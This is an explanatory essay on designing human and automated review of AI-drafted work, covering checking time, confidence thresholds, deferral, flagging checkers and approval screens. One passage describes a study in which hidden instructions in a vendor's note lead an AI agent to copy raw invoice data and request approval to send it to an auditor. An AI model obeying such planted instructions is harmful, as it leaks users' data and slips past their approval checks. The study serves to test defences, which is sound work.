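The 109 minutes may be an overestimate, since the graders were seeing each task for the first time and someone who had set the task would probably need less. But Patwardhan and colleagues also assume that reviewers recognise every unsatisfactory draft, and they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

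How much checking is worthwhile depends on how long it takes compared with doing the job. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool can be worth its cost even when people review all its output, provided that checking is much faster than producing the work, as when software copies fields from documents. In work that is mostly judgement, checking a draft takes nearly as long as deciding the matter oneself, so the tool isn't worth its cost.

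One company ran into this limit after it ordered its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Automated review also replaced some of the human review. The company kept pace by bypassing human reviewers rather than getting them to review faster, and changes still took longer from start to finish.

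### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for *s*(*V*) makes the most doubtful assumption, that a reviewer who looks for long enough will find any defect. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) reviews experiments, many of them done for the US Army, in which people looked for targets in images. The formula worked well when a trained observer looked for a small bright spot on a plain background. In more realistic scenes, the chance of finding the target often levelled off below 100%, however long people looked.

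This matters a great deal for written drafts, because no amount of time helps a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error. Suppose she can find only a share *P* of defects, however long she looks. The same calculation as before then gives a missed-defect rate of

$$(1-P)\,q + \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

provided that checking is still worthwhile. If the insurer's reviewer can recognise only 70% of defects, then with κ at 5 minutes about 17.5 defective letters in every 1,000 get through, instead of 8.5. Better drafting software now does help customers. If it halved the defect rate, only about 13 would get through. Lijo's claim that better drafts save time without reducing missed defects therefore seems too strong for any job where some errors are beyond the reviewer.

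The formula also describes someone who searches at random and may check the same place twice. A reviewer with a checklist can do better, because she looks at everything once and then stops. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats random search as the lower limit on an inspector's performance and systematic search as the upper limit. When Lijo tried other detection curves in simulations, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the defect rate, but too much trust still never made the work slower or better.

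A second assumption is that each draft has at most one defect. The insurer's letter gave the wrong deductible, approved an undecided claim and invented a payment date, so a reviewer who corrects only the deductible before sending it has missed two defects. *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search* notes that people miss many targets when they don't know how many there are, because it is hard to decide when to stop looking. If the reviewer can send a bad letter back, as a journal referee can, she only needs to find one defect. The model also leaves out the harm reviewers do when they spoil sound drafts.

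Even where the assumptions hold, Lijo's formula is better at showing how long a reviewer should look than at predicting how long she will, because people don't seem to adjust their checking as it recommends. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) asked ten students to inspect circuit boards under different defect rates and costs. The students stopped after one or two complete scans. When they were looking for a single fault, only the kind of fault affected when they stopped. In a more complex task in *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), people took some account of probabilities and costs when deciding whether something was a defect, but they often fell back on simple rules, such as always stopping after one scan.

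### Who pays for a missed defect

The cost of a missed defect, *c*, is often the hardest number to estimate. Baudin points out that for a manufacturer it consists mostly of damage to the company's reputation. An organisation can avoid guessing by working out how high the cost would have to be before checking paid. This happens when

$$c > R + \frac{\kappa}{q}$$

With κ at 5 minutes, the insurer's threshold is about 177 minutes. If the insurer is sure that a wrong letter does harm equivalent to more than three hours of work, it should check its letters, even if it can't say whether the true figure is ten hours or fifty. It still needs a better estimate to decide how long to spend checking each letter.

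But the reviewer may not bear this loss herself. Suppose a wrong letter takes up ten hours for the insurer and its customer but only one for her, for instance in dealing with a complaint. Her own break-even rate is then 5/50, or 10%. Only 3% of letters are defective, so she has no selfish reason to check any. With κ at one minute, her break-even rate falls to 2%, and it is worth her looking at each letter for about 24 seconds. Easier checking helps here too, but she still has reason to check less than the full loss would justify.

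*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict in a related model. A worker can do a task herself, have an AI do it and check the result, or have an AI do it without checking. She picks whatever is best for her, while her employer cares more about whether the result is right. A small difference in how well two workers can check may lead one to check carefully and the other not at all. More capable AI can also make the employer worse off, because workers who are bad at checking become more willing to hand over tasks they should do themselves. All of this can happen even if the worker is neither biased nor mistaken, but the damage is greater if she overestimates the AI.

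To show how the model could be applied, Huang and colleagues use records of one clinician who judged 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician was about a third faster with the AI, but matched the experts on every finding in 15 cases, compared with 17 without it. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

### An AI reviewer that checked all or nothing

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, because it is easy to control what a language model believes about the drafts it checks. The reviewer received short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could use a tool to look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking all nine figures took nine lookups.

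According to Lijo's instructions, a lookup took three minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, and it was better than no check if more than 4.5% (27/600) of the drafts were defective.

In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true defect rate. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but rarely by a gradual increase. In 96% of reviews, it made either nine lookups or none. At a defect rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked everything. This all-or-nothing pattern is closer to Deming's rule for factories than to Lijo's formula.

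Partial checks would sometimes have been slightly better than full checks or none. In a separate test on defective drafts, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup and 48% with three. At a defect rate of 5%, a single lookup would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with either, after accounting for missed errors.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts and told it that 3% were defective, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts. When told the true rate, it made lookups in every review and no wrong figures got through. By the time values in the instructions, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of harm per draft.

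The errors got through because the reviewer didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified but checked nothing.

The experiment tested only one model, whose instructions stated the costs, and it can't show how people would behave. But it gives a reason not to tell an automated checker that the drafts are usually good, unless someone has measured how good they are.

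Lijo also ran the reviewer on drafts without planted errors, and told it nothing about their quality. It checked every line of 20 briefs by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and found nothing to correct. Sonnet 5.5 also made no errors when it wrote the briefs alone, and using the two models together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Haiku 5.5 had made no errors in any of its 140 briefs. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough to show that its defect rate was below the 4.5% break-even point, so the review wasn't worth the money.

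## Choosing which drafts a person reviews

The calculations so far treat all drafts alike, so the reviewer spends the same time on each. But a letter that wrongly refuses a claim does more harm than one with an old phone number, and some letters are more likely to be wrong than others. An organisation short of reviewing time can use these differences to decide which drafts a person reviews.

### Every draft, or a random sample

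If a person reviews every draft, nobody has to predict where the defects will be. This makes sense when there are few drafts, when checking is much faster than drafting, or when any mistake would do serious harm. But the work grows with the number of drafts, and when reviewers can't keep up, some drafts go unread, often without anyone having chosen which.

Something like this happened at the software company that ordered its developers to double their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the number of code changes roughly tripled, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. So people reviewed more than twice as many changes, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that drew a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and the share with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

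The study found no sudden drop in quality, and developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. But reversals are a crude measure, because developers can take a long time to notice a defect or to undo it. The study recommends deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

Reviewing a random sample takes little time but protects few customers. If the insurer's reviewer reads 100 of the 1,000 letters, she will see about three of the 30 defects and catch about two. The sample is mainly useful, as in an audit, for estimating how many defects are in the other 900 letters.

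### Stakes and reversibility

Another option is to send a person the drafts that could do the most harm. Suppose one letter has a 1% chance of a mistake that would take 100 hours to put right, and another has a 10% chance of a mistake that would take half an hour. The expected time spent on corrections is one hour for the first letter and three minutes for the second, so the reviewer should read the first, even though it is more likely to be correct.

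Reversibility matters because a mistake does less harm if someone can undo it. An organisation can sometimes make mistakes easier to undo, for example by holding routine letters in an outbox until the evening.

Rules based on stakes are easy to write because they depend on things like the size of a payment or whether a command deletes files, and nobody needs to know how accurate the drafting system is to apply them. But they are a poor guide to where the errors are. If 200 of the 1,000 letters refuse a claim and defects are spread evenly, a reviewer who reads only refusals will see six of the 30 defects.

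A serious defect can also appear in a reply to a routine question. The letter that promised payment on an undecided claim was answering a routine question about storm cover, so a rule that sorts letters by the customer's question would have let it through without review. Sorting letters by what they commit the insurer to is safer.

### Confidence thresholds

Many drafting systems can estimate how likely a draft is to be right. Some models' output includes a confidence level in words. With others, software can read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, or run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The system sends drafts that score above a cut-off, called a confidence threshold, and holds those below it for a person to review.

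DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out where to put the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a draft is right, *w* the cost of letting a wrong one through and *r* the cost of a review. Sending the draft out unread costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average, so a person should review it when

$$p < 1 - \frac{r}{w}$$

If a review takes six minutes and a wrong letter costs 600, the threshold is 99%. This is the break-even defect rate applied to a single draft.

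The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every defect. If she catches only 70%, a review prevents 70% of the expected harm, and the threshold falls to 98.6%. There is less reason to send drafts to a reviewer who misses more defects.

The threshold works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches actual accuracy. Of the drafts with 99% confidence, 99% should be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any consistent over- or underconfidence raises costs, and a high threshold leaves little room for error. Suppose the insurer's system is overconfident by two percentage points. A letter with a 97% chance of being right then scores 99% and goes out unread. Since 97% is the average for the insurer's letters, a typical letter would skip review.

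DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it handed a decision over. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in particular situations its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

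The models also had different confidence thresholds for acting. Some acted with little more than a 50% chance of being right, while others usually handed over even at 90%. An organisation that lets a model decide when to ask for help adopts a threshold it didn't choose. Instructions helped somewhat. GPT-5-mini made the better choice 87% of the time, up from 65%, when it was allowed to reason for longer and was told that an error cost four times as much as a review.

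Newer models are sometimes much better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was almost perfectly calibrated. Yet its average confidence was only 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Choosing which drafts to review also requires confidence scores that differ between good and bad drafts. A system that scores every letter 97% and is right 97% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its bad letters from its good ones.

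Calibration can also get worse as the work gets harder. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit from the company Toryx, Sánchez (2026) tested leading models from six companies on questions about financial documents. They were right 83% to 89% of the time when they had only the relevant files, and 68% to 81% when they had to search a full folder. Sánchez warns that they state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. A buyer also can't rely on accuracy alone to choose a well-calibrated model, because in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated. The insurer would have to compare confidence with accuracy on its own letters.

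### Invoices and sales quotes

Accounts departments already use confidence thresholds for invoices. A clerk has to record which supplier sent each invoice, which property it concerns and which account should pay. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a post by a researcher who works with the software company PredictAP, describes a system that fills in these fields, gives each one a confidence score and sends doubtful invoices to a clerk. Separate scores are useful because all three fields have to be right. If each field independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole invoice has only an 86% chance. Separate scores also show the clerk which fields to check.

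As the post points out, a score of 90% should mean the system is right in nine out of ten comparable cases, but it isn't obvious which invoices are comparable. This month's water bill resembles last month's, but an invoice from a familiar supplier may be for a different kind of purchase at a different property. A system can be well calibrated over all invoices and still be far too confident about the unusual ones.

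PredictAP retrains its models every day on the clerks' corrections. Clerks should therefore have fewer drafts to correct over time, though the models can also pick up the clerks' mistakes. The post describes how the system works but doesn't show how well it performs, because it gives no figures for accuracy or time saved.

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) combines a threshold with rules based on the stakes. Its software handles changes to sales quotes, such as a customer asking for a discount. Ordinary code calculates the profit margin and sends the quote to a manager if the margin is below 5% or the discount is above 8%. For other quotes, a language model chooses whether to commit the change. If the model's confidence is low, a salesperson decides.

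Liu and Du used a separate set of cases with known answers to set the threshold at the lowest level where no more than 10% of the decisions above it were wrong. In a test with 1,512 simulated decisions, the rules sent 42.5% to a manager and 19.5% to the salesperson, and the software settled the other 38% alone. About 10.6% of the software's own decisions on whether to commit were wrong, just above the 10% target. Liu and Du calculated confidence from the probabilities of the model's possible answers. On average, these were within about two percentage points of actual accuracy, while prompting the same model to rate its confidence produced figures that were off by more than 12 points.

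The test included 49 risky quotes that broke no rule at first but would break one the next day, when cost changes made them too unprofitable. The rules alone would have caught none of these. The full system sent 34 of them to a person and missed 15, but it also sent managers 90 quotes unnecessarily.

### Learning to defer

A threshold takes into account whether the machine is likely to be wrong, but not whether the reviewer would do any better. In learning to defer, developers train a system to make this comparison. They give it past cases with the right answer and the decision a person made, and it learns which cases to keep and which to hand over. If *m* is the machine's chance of being right on a case and *h* is the person's, it should hand over when

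$$(h - m)\,w > r$$

For the insurer, this means that the reviewer has to be at least one percentage point more likely to be right than the machine. Suppose the machine is right about 90% of letters on storm damage and 90% of letters on an obscure tax rule, while the reviewer is right about 99% and 85%. A 99% threshold would send her both kinds. A system that has learned to defer would send her only the storm letters. (The tax letters probably need a tax expert.)

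*Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper, found that the method gave more accurate results than handing the same number of cases to a person based on the machine's lowest confidence scores.

The method helps most when people and machines make different mistakes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 image-recognition programs with people who labelled the same small photographs. Every program was more accurate overall than the people, but the people did better on the photographs where the programs had low confidence. This supports sending people the cases where a machine has low confidence, at least when that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

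Learning to defer requires good estimates of both the person's accuracy and the machine's. If the past cases used for training come from a short trial with alert reviewers, the system will overestimate how well the same people do after months of routine approval. It will then send them drafts they judge no better than the machine does.

Reviewers also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue to the problem. Sending one more draft to a busy reviewer delays the others, so the decision to send it should account for that delay. The best threshold for review therefore changes with the backlog, and a doubtful draft that is worth reviewing when the queue is short may not be when 200 others are waiting.

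Their model also shows how a system can become overconfident without anyone finding out. The organisation learns whether a draft was right only if a person reviews it. If the first ten letters with a confidence score of 90% all turn out to be correct, and the system then treats such letters as always right, it will stop sending them to the reviewer and never get the evidence that would correct it. But ten correct letters in a row would happen 5% of the time even if only 74% of such letters were right. Saketos and colleagues' system uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the evidence, so it keeps sending letters for review until there is enough evidence to stop.

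### Letters that a checker flags

The insurer can have an automated checker examine every letter and send the reviewer only those it flags, instead of relying on the drafting system's own confidence. Suppose the checker flags 150 of the 1,000 letters, and these contain 21 of the 30 defects. Now 14% of the letters the reviewer sees are defective instead of 3%, which should help her because people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare.

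If she still spends one minute on each letter, though, she will catch only about 13 defects instead of 18, because nine defects are in letters she no longer reads. She should use some of the time she has saved to read more carefully. By the search formula from the last section, at three minutes a letter she would catch nearly 20 of the 21 defects in the letters she does read. That would take seven and a half hours, while reading everything took almost seventeen hours and caught 18.

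How many letters a checker should flag depends on the cost of a missed defect. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested AI checkers on text with known errors. In one test, the checkers had to decide whether an AI-written answer contradicted its source document or went beyond it. Three of them had almost the same overall score but made very different mistakes. Applied to the insurer's 1,000 letters, their error rates would give these results:

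| Checker | Letters flagged | Defects among them | Share of flagged letters with a defect | Defects nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 308 | 28 | 9% | 2 |
| jev | 164 | 24 | 15% | 6 |
| Perplexity Decider | 52 | 21 | 40% | 9 |

A reviewer would probably like Perplexity Decider best, because so many of its flags are right. But if each missed defect adds ten hours of work, the insurer should prefer GPT-6 Sol, even though ten of every eleven letters it flags are sound. At three minutes a letter, Perplexity Decider's shorter queue would save about 13 hours a day, but the extra defects it misses would add about 77. The reviewer might, however, start to ignore GPT-6 Sol because its flags are so often wrong.

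The checkers did worse on some other kinds of error. For example, jev missed 49% of the self-contradictions in one set of documents and 81% in another. The insurer's results would therefore depend on which kinds of error its letters contain.

### The errors nobody foresaw

One of the main arguments for human review is that people notice anomalies nobody predicted. Routing by flags undermines this argument, because a checker is least likely to flag errors that its builders and testers didn't anticipate. If the reviewer reads only flagged letters, the ones where her judgement would add most go to customers without review.

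A language model with a general instruction reduces this problem, but it may share the drafting model's blind spots and its preference for its own output. The image programs that Liu, Wei and colleagues tested tended to make the same mistakes, even when they had different designs or were trained on different people's labels.

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compared AI reviewers' comments with those of human referees on 20 submissions to computer architecture conferences. For each paper, software chose ten AI reviewers from a pool of 200, each instructed to focus on different concerns. On average, they raised 85% of the human referees' concerns. They found 96% of the major ones but only 41% of the minor ones.

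They also made about 94 comments on each paper, and 29 of these matched nothing a referee had written. Using only four AI reviewers reduced the unmatched comments to nine, but those four found only 72% of the referees' concerns.

Wu calls the unmatched comments false alarms but accepts that some may be valid. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature journals and judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. An insurer could likewise count valid flags as errors if it treats every flag its reviewer dismisses as the checker's mistake.

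The 85% may be too high, because an AI model decided which comments matched and counted related points as matches. In the study of Nature papers, three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but made only about 46% of the same specific criticisms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI in which 49% of survey respondents agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

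Wu also looked at why the AI reviewers missed things. In 83% of cases, none of the ten had instructions that covered the topic. In the other 17%, a suitable reviewer read the paper but didn't raise the point. An AI model classified the cases, but the result fits the worry about unforeseen errors.

The insurer can keep some protection by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged letters. The 850 unflagged letters contain nine defects, a rate of about 1.1%, which is still slightly above the 0.85% at which checking breaks even when κ is five minutes. A 10% sample is 85 letters and contains about one defect on average, though on four days out of ten it will contain none.

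Such a sample finds new problems slowly. Suppose a software update introduces a new defect that affects two unflagged letters a day. With a 10% sample and a 60% catch rate, the reviewer will take about eight working days on average to catch the first one, and by then about 17 letters will have had the defect. Sampling is still better than waiting for customers to complain. The insurer could take a larger sample for a few weeks after each update.

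### Flags and ordinary review together

A simulation of errors in food benefits gives some idea of what is lost when people review only flagged cases. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poorer American households buy food. From October 2027, states will pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total. One way to avoid this is to have experienced staff check cases before the money goes out.

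In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used state audit results from real cases to simulate three ways of directing these checks. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks the cases and staff search the riskiest for errors. In AI-based review, a language model flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip, and staff check only those. In the combined version, staff check the flags first and then use ordinary review on cases without any.

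Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started at or above 6%. The flags alone brought 19 of them below that level, risk-based review brought 25, and the combination brought 26. Where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as combined review, because staff had to search for errors instead of going straight to them.

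In Massachusetts, staff could check every flag and still not reach the target, because the model could flag only errors that left some trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, for example, the model has no document to compare.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, because no AI system examined any cases. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of visible errors (those that left a trace), that 80% of its flags would be right, and that staff would correct 80% of the real errors they checked. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that an ordinary search of one part of a case would succeed half the time. Staff who checked only the flags would then correct 64% of visible errors and no invisible ones, while a full search would correct 50% of both. Checking only the flags would therefore correct more errors than a full search only if more than about 78% of errors were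 visible.

When Chohlas-Wood changed which errors the AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions that succeeded with flags alone ranged from 14 to 27. With flags and ordinary review combined, the number ranged only from 25 to 27, because ordinary review made up for much of what the AI missed.

The District of Columbia just missed the target under combined review, partly because staff who had checked the flags in a case didn't search the rest of it. Similarly, the insurer's reviewer may correct the wrong deductible that the checker flagged, then send the letter with the invented payment date still in it. In another version of the simulation, staff worked through cases in order of risk and also searched the unflagged parts. All 27 jurisdictions then reached the target, but most needed more staff time, because reviewers spent longer on each risky case before getting to the remaining flags.

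## Designing the review step to be quick

Once the insurer has decided which letters a person should read, it can speed up each review in two ways. It can lower κ, the average time the reviewer needs to find a defect, or it can lower *V*, the time she spends looking. Lowering *V* alone reduces the catch rate, because in the search formula that rate depends on *V* divided by κ. A reviewer who catches 60% of defects in one minute would catch only 37% in half a minute. If a better screen also halved κ, she would still catch 60%, but a manager who counts only letters per hour would see the same gain in both cases.

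*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens for an AI agent, and the quickest one let through the most bad actions. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

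Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 volunteers per screen. The first screen had a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also had the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth had the same facts as the third, plus a statement above the buttons that connected the relevant steps: the file came from raw invoice rows, and the agent would now send it to the auditor.

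| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Same facts, connected | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 23 seconds |

The last column is an estimate from the search formula, with the median time as *V*. It is rough because the first two screens left out facts that some of the violations depended on. It suggests that people caught more with the second and third screens mainly because they looked for longer, and that only the fourth made violations quicker to find. People were also better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones with the fourth screen (sensitivity 1.8) than with the first (1.3), so they had not just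 become warier.

The fourth screen's lead over the third could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Half the requests these volunteers saw contained a violation, so they had far more reason to stay alert than someone reviewing drafts that are 97% sound.

### The source beside each claim

The most direct way to lower κ is to put the evidence next to the claim, so the reviewer can compare the two figures without searching for one. In the earlier example, this cut κ from five minutes to one and reduced the insurer's total cost per letter by almost two-thirds.

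*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the effort of checking matters. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI picked one of four exits from a maze, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

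In small and medium mazes, seeing the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers, presumably because following a highlighted line is much quicker than solving a big maze. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") contained the same path but did no better than the answer alone. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. However, software that can turn the path blue can already detect that the answer is wrong, so it hardly needs a person to reject it.

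*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld collected 29 results on whether people working with an AI did better than either alone. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five teams beat both the person and the AI. In the other 24, it did not, and only three teams beat both. Those three did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, so knowing the results could have influenced how they sorted them.

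In two of their examples, an AI gives an answer and highlights text to support it. In the first, the AI says where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence about his birth in Ulm from a trusted source, which is enough to verify the answer. In the second, the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That highlight isn't enough, because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

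For the insurer, this means printing the deductible from the policy summary beside the one in the letter. A reference such as "policy summary, section 4" is more like the written directions through the maze, because the reviewer still has to find and read the section.

A genuine source can also be incomplete. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted path through a maze proves there is a way out, but not that it is the shortest one. To check that it is the shortest, people would need to see the best path to every exit. Similarly, a line in the policy summary can confirm a $5,000 deductible but omit an amendment that changed it last month. So the screen should also show the latest amendment, or state that there is none.

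Some reviewers don't read the source at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A source also doesn't help reviewers who can't interpret it, as when reviewers in Beck's experiment couldn't interpret the rules for emissions figures.

### Only what changed

Many of the insurer's letters probably share most of their wording. If the insurer's lawyers have approved a standard letter, the reviewer can concentrate on the words the software filled in or altered, which might be 40 out of 200. Programmers call a list of such changes a diff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present it as one diff, so that the reviewer can judge related changes together.

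Users seem to want to see what changed in a revision. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent, and several wanted to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the old one. This is weaker evidence than a measured catch rate.

For an agent's command, the useful comparison is between the files before and after it runs, but approval prompts usually show the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and attributed 31 of them partly to prompts that gave users too little information. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

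A diff doesn't help when the model writes every letter from scratch, because the whole letter shows up as new. It also can't show what should have changed but didn't, such as a standard sentence with the phone number of an office that has closed. The software has to compare the draft with the last version that a person approved. If it compares each draft with the one before, a defect that the reviewer overlooks once will never appear as a change again.

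### Marks on doubtful passages

Highlighting lowers κ by showing the reviewer where a defect probably is, so the benefit depends on what the software highlights. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers completed three tasks with AI-written code. For one task, the software highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. For another, it highlighted words that earlier programmers had tended to change when they fixed the same code. For the third, it highlighted nothing.

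The programmers took an average of 8.6 minutes with highlights based on earlier changes, 9.6 minutes with highlights based on the model's uncertainty, and 9.3 minutes without any. The time difference between the two kinds of highlight was statistically significant, while the advantage of highlights based on earlier changes over no highlights was borderline. The programmers' code passed 50%, 30% and 38% of the tests respectively, but these differences could be due to chance.

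The highlights based on earlier changes were close to the best an organisation could hope for, because six people had already worked on the same code. But they were still incomplete. In one task they marked a stray zero, and deleting it made the code pass every test, but the code would still have failed in a rare case that the tests didn't cover.

When the programmers saw these highlights, they left 87% of the unmarked code unchanged, compared with 79% of all the code when nothing was marked. This is weak evidence that highlights draw attention away from everything else, because the unmarked code was also the part that needed the fewest changes.

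*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives a better test because it used machine translations with 13 planted critical errors, such as inverted numbers and statements turned into their opposites. Twenty-four professional translators corrected these translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Those who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the critical errors than those who saw none. Yet most of them thought they would have found the same errors without the highlights, and some found the highlights distracting.

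The highlights didn't make translators consistently faster, even when the highlights marked the places that other professionals had changed. Translators working into Italian with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while translators working into Dutch with highlights changed about a third less and concentrated on the highlighted words. Only three translators per language worked with each kind of highlight, so much about these differences remains uncertain.

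Automated reviews likewise influence where code reviewers look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review short programs with planted problems. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues in it and mostly looked at the lines it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers who worked alone, but did not find more of the serious ones.

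Some of the developers instead started from a review that covered every planted problem, but they saved no time either, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A mark lowers κ only if the reviewer can quickly tell whether it is right.

The clearest example of reviewers missing unmarked defects comes from a small study of chest X-rays. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 X-rays with boxes around suspicious spots, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers placed the boxes to mark 80% of the abnormalities.

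All three radiologists found more of the marked abnormalities when the boxes were displayed. But on 12 X-rays where the software had missed the abnormality and drawn no boxes at all, one radiologist found eight abnormalities with the box display off and only two with it on. Over all the X-rays, this radiologist's detection rate rose only from 79% to 81%, almost exactly the software's own rate, because the losses on unmarked abnormalities nearly cancelled the gains on marked ones.

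The other two radiologists did slightly better with the boxes on those 12 X-rays. The radiologists also looked at more of the lungs on X-rays with a correctly marked abnormality. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography study in which AI marks led readers to look at less of the breast, although their accuracy improved. Marks don't always narrow the search, but an average can hide one reviewer who has almost stopped searching.

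Marks may also change how people interpret what they find. In an experiment reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the software had marked the wrong place.

### A question with an answer

A specific question makes review quicker because the reviewer doesn't have to work out what to check. If the question is "Has anyone approved this claim?", the reviewer can look up the answer in the claim file, and "no" is a normal reply. A reviewer who is asked only "Approve?" is more likely to respond with a general impression of the draft.

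In a similar study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people answers from the web-browsing agent with one of three summaries: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to evidence, or a checklist. The checklist listed the requirements a correct answer must meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

People caught 65% of the wrong answers with the checklist, 52% with the linked text and 39% with the flowchart. Those who trusted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The checklist took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different tasks, and only two of those had wrong answers, so the ranking is tentative.

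The researchers then built a new screen around the checklist and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A designer who measured only speed and satisfaction would have judged the screen a success.

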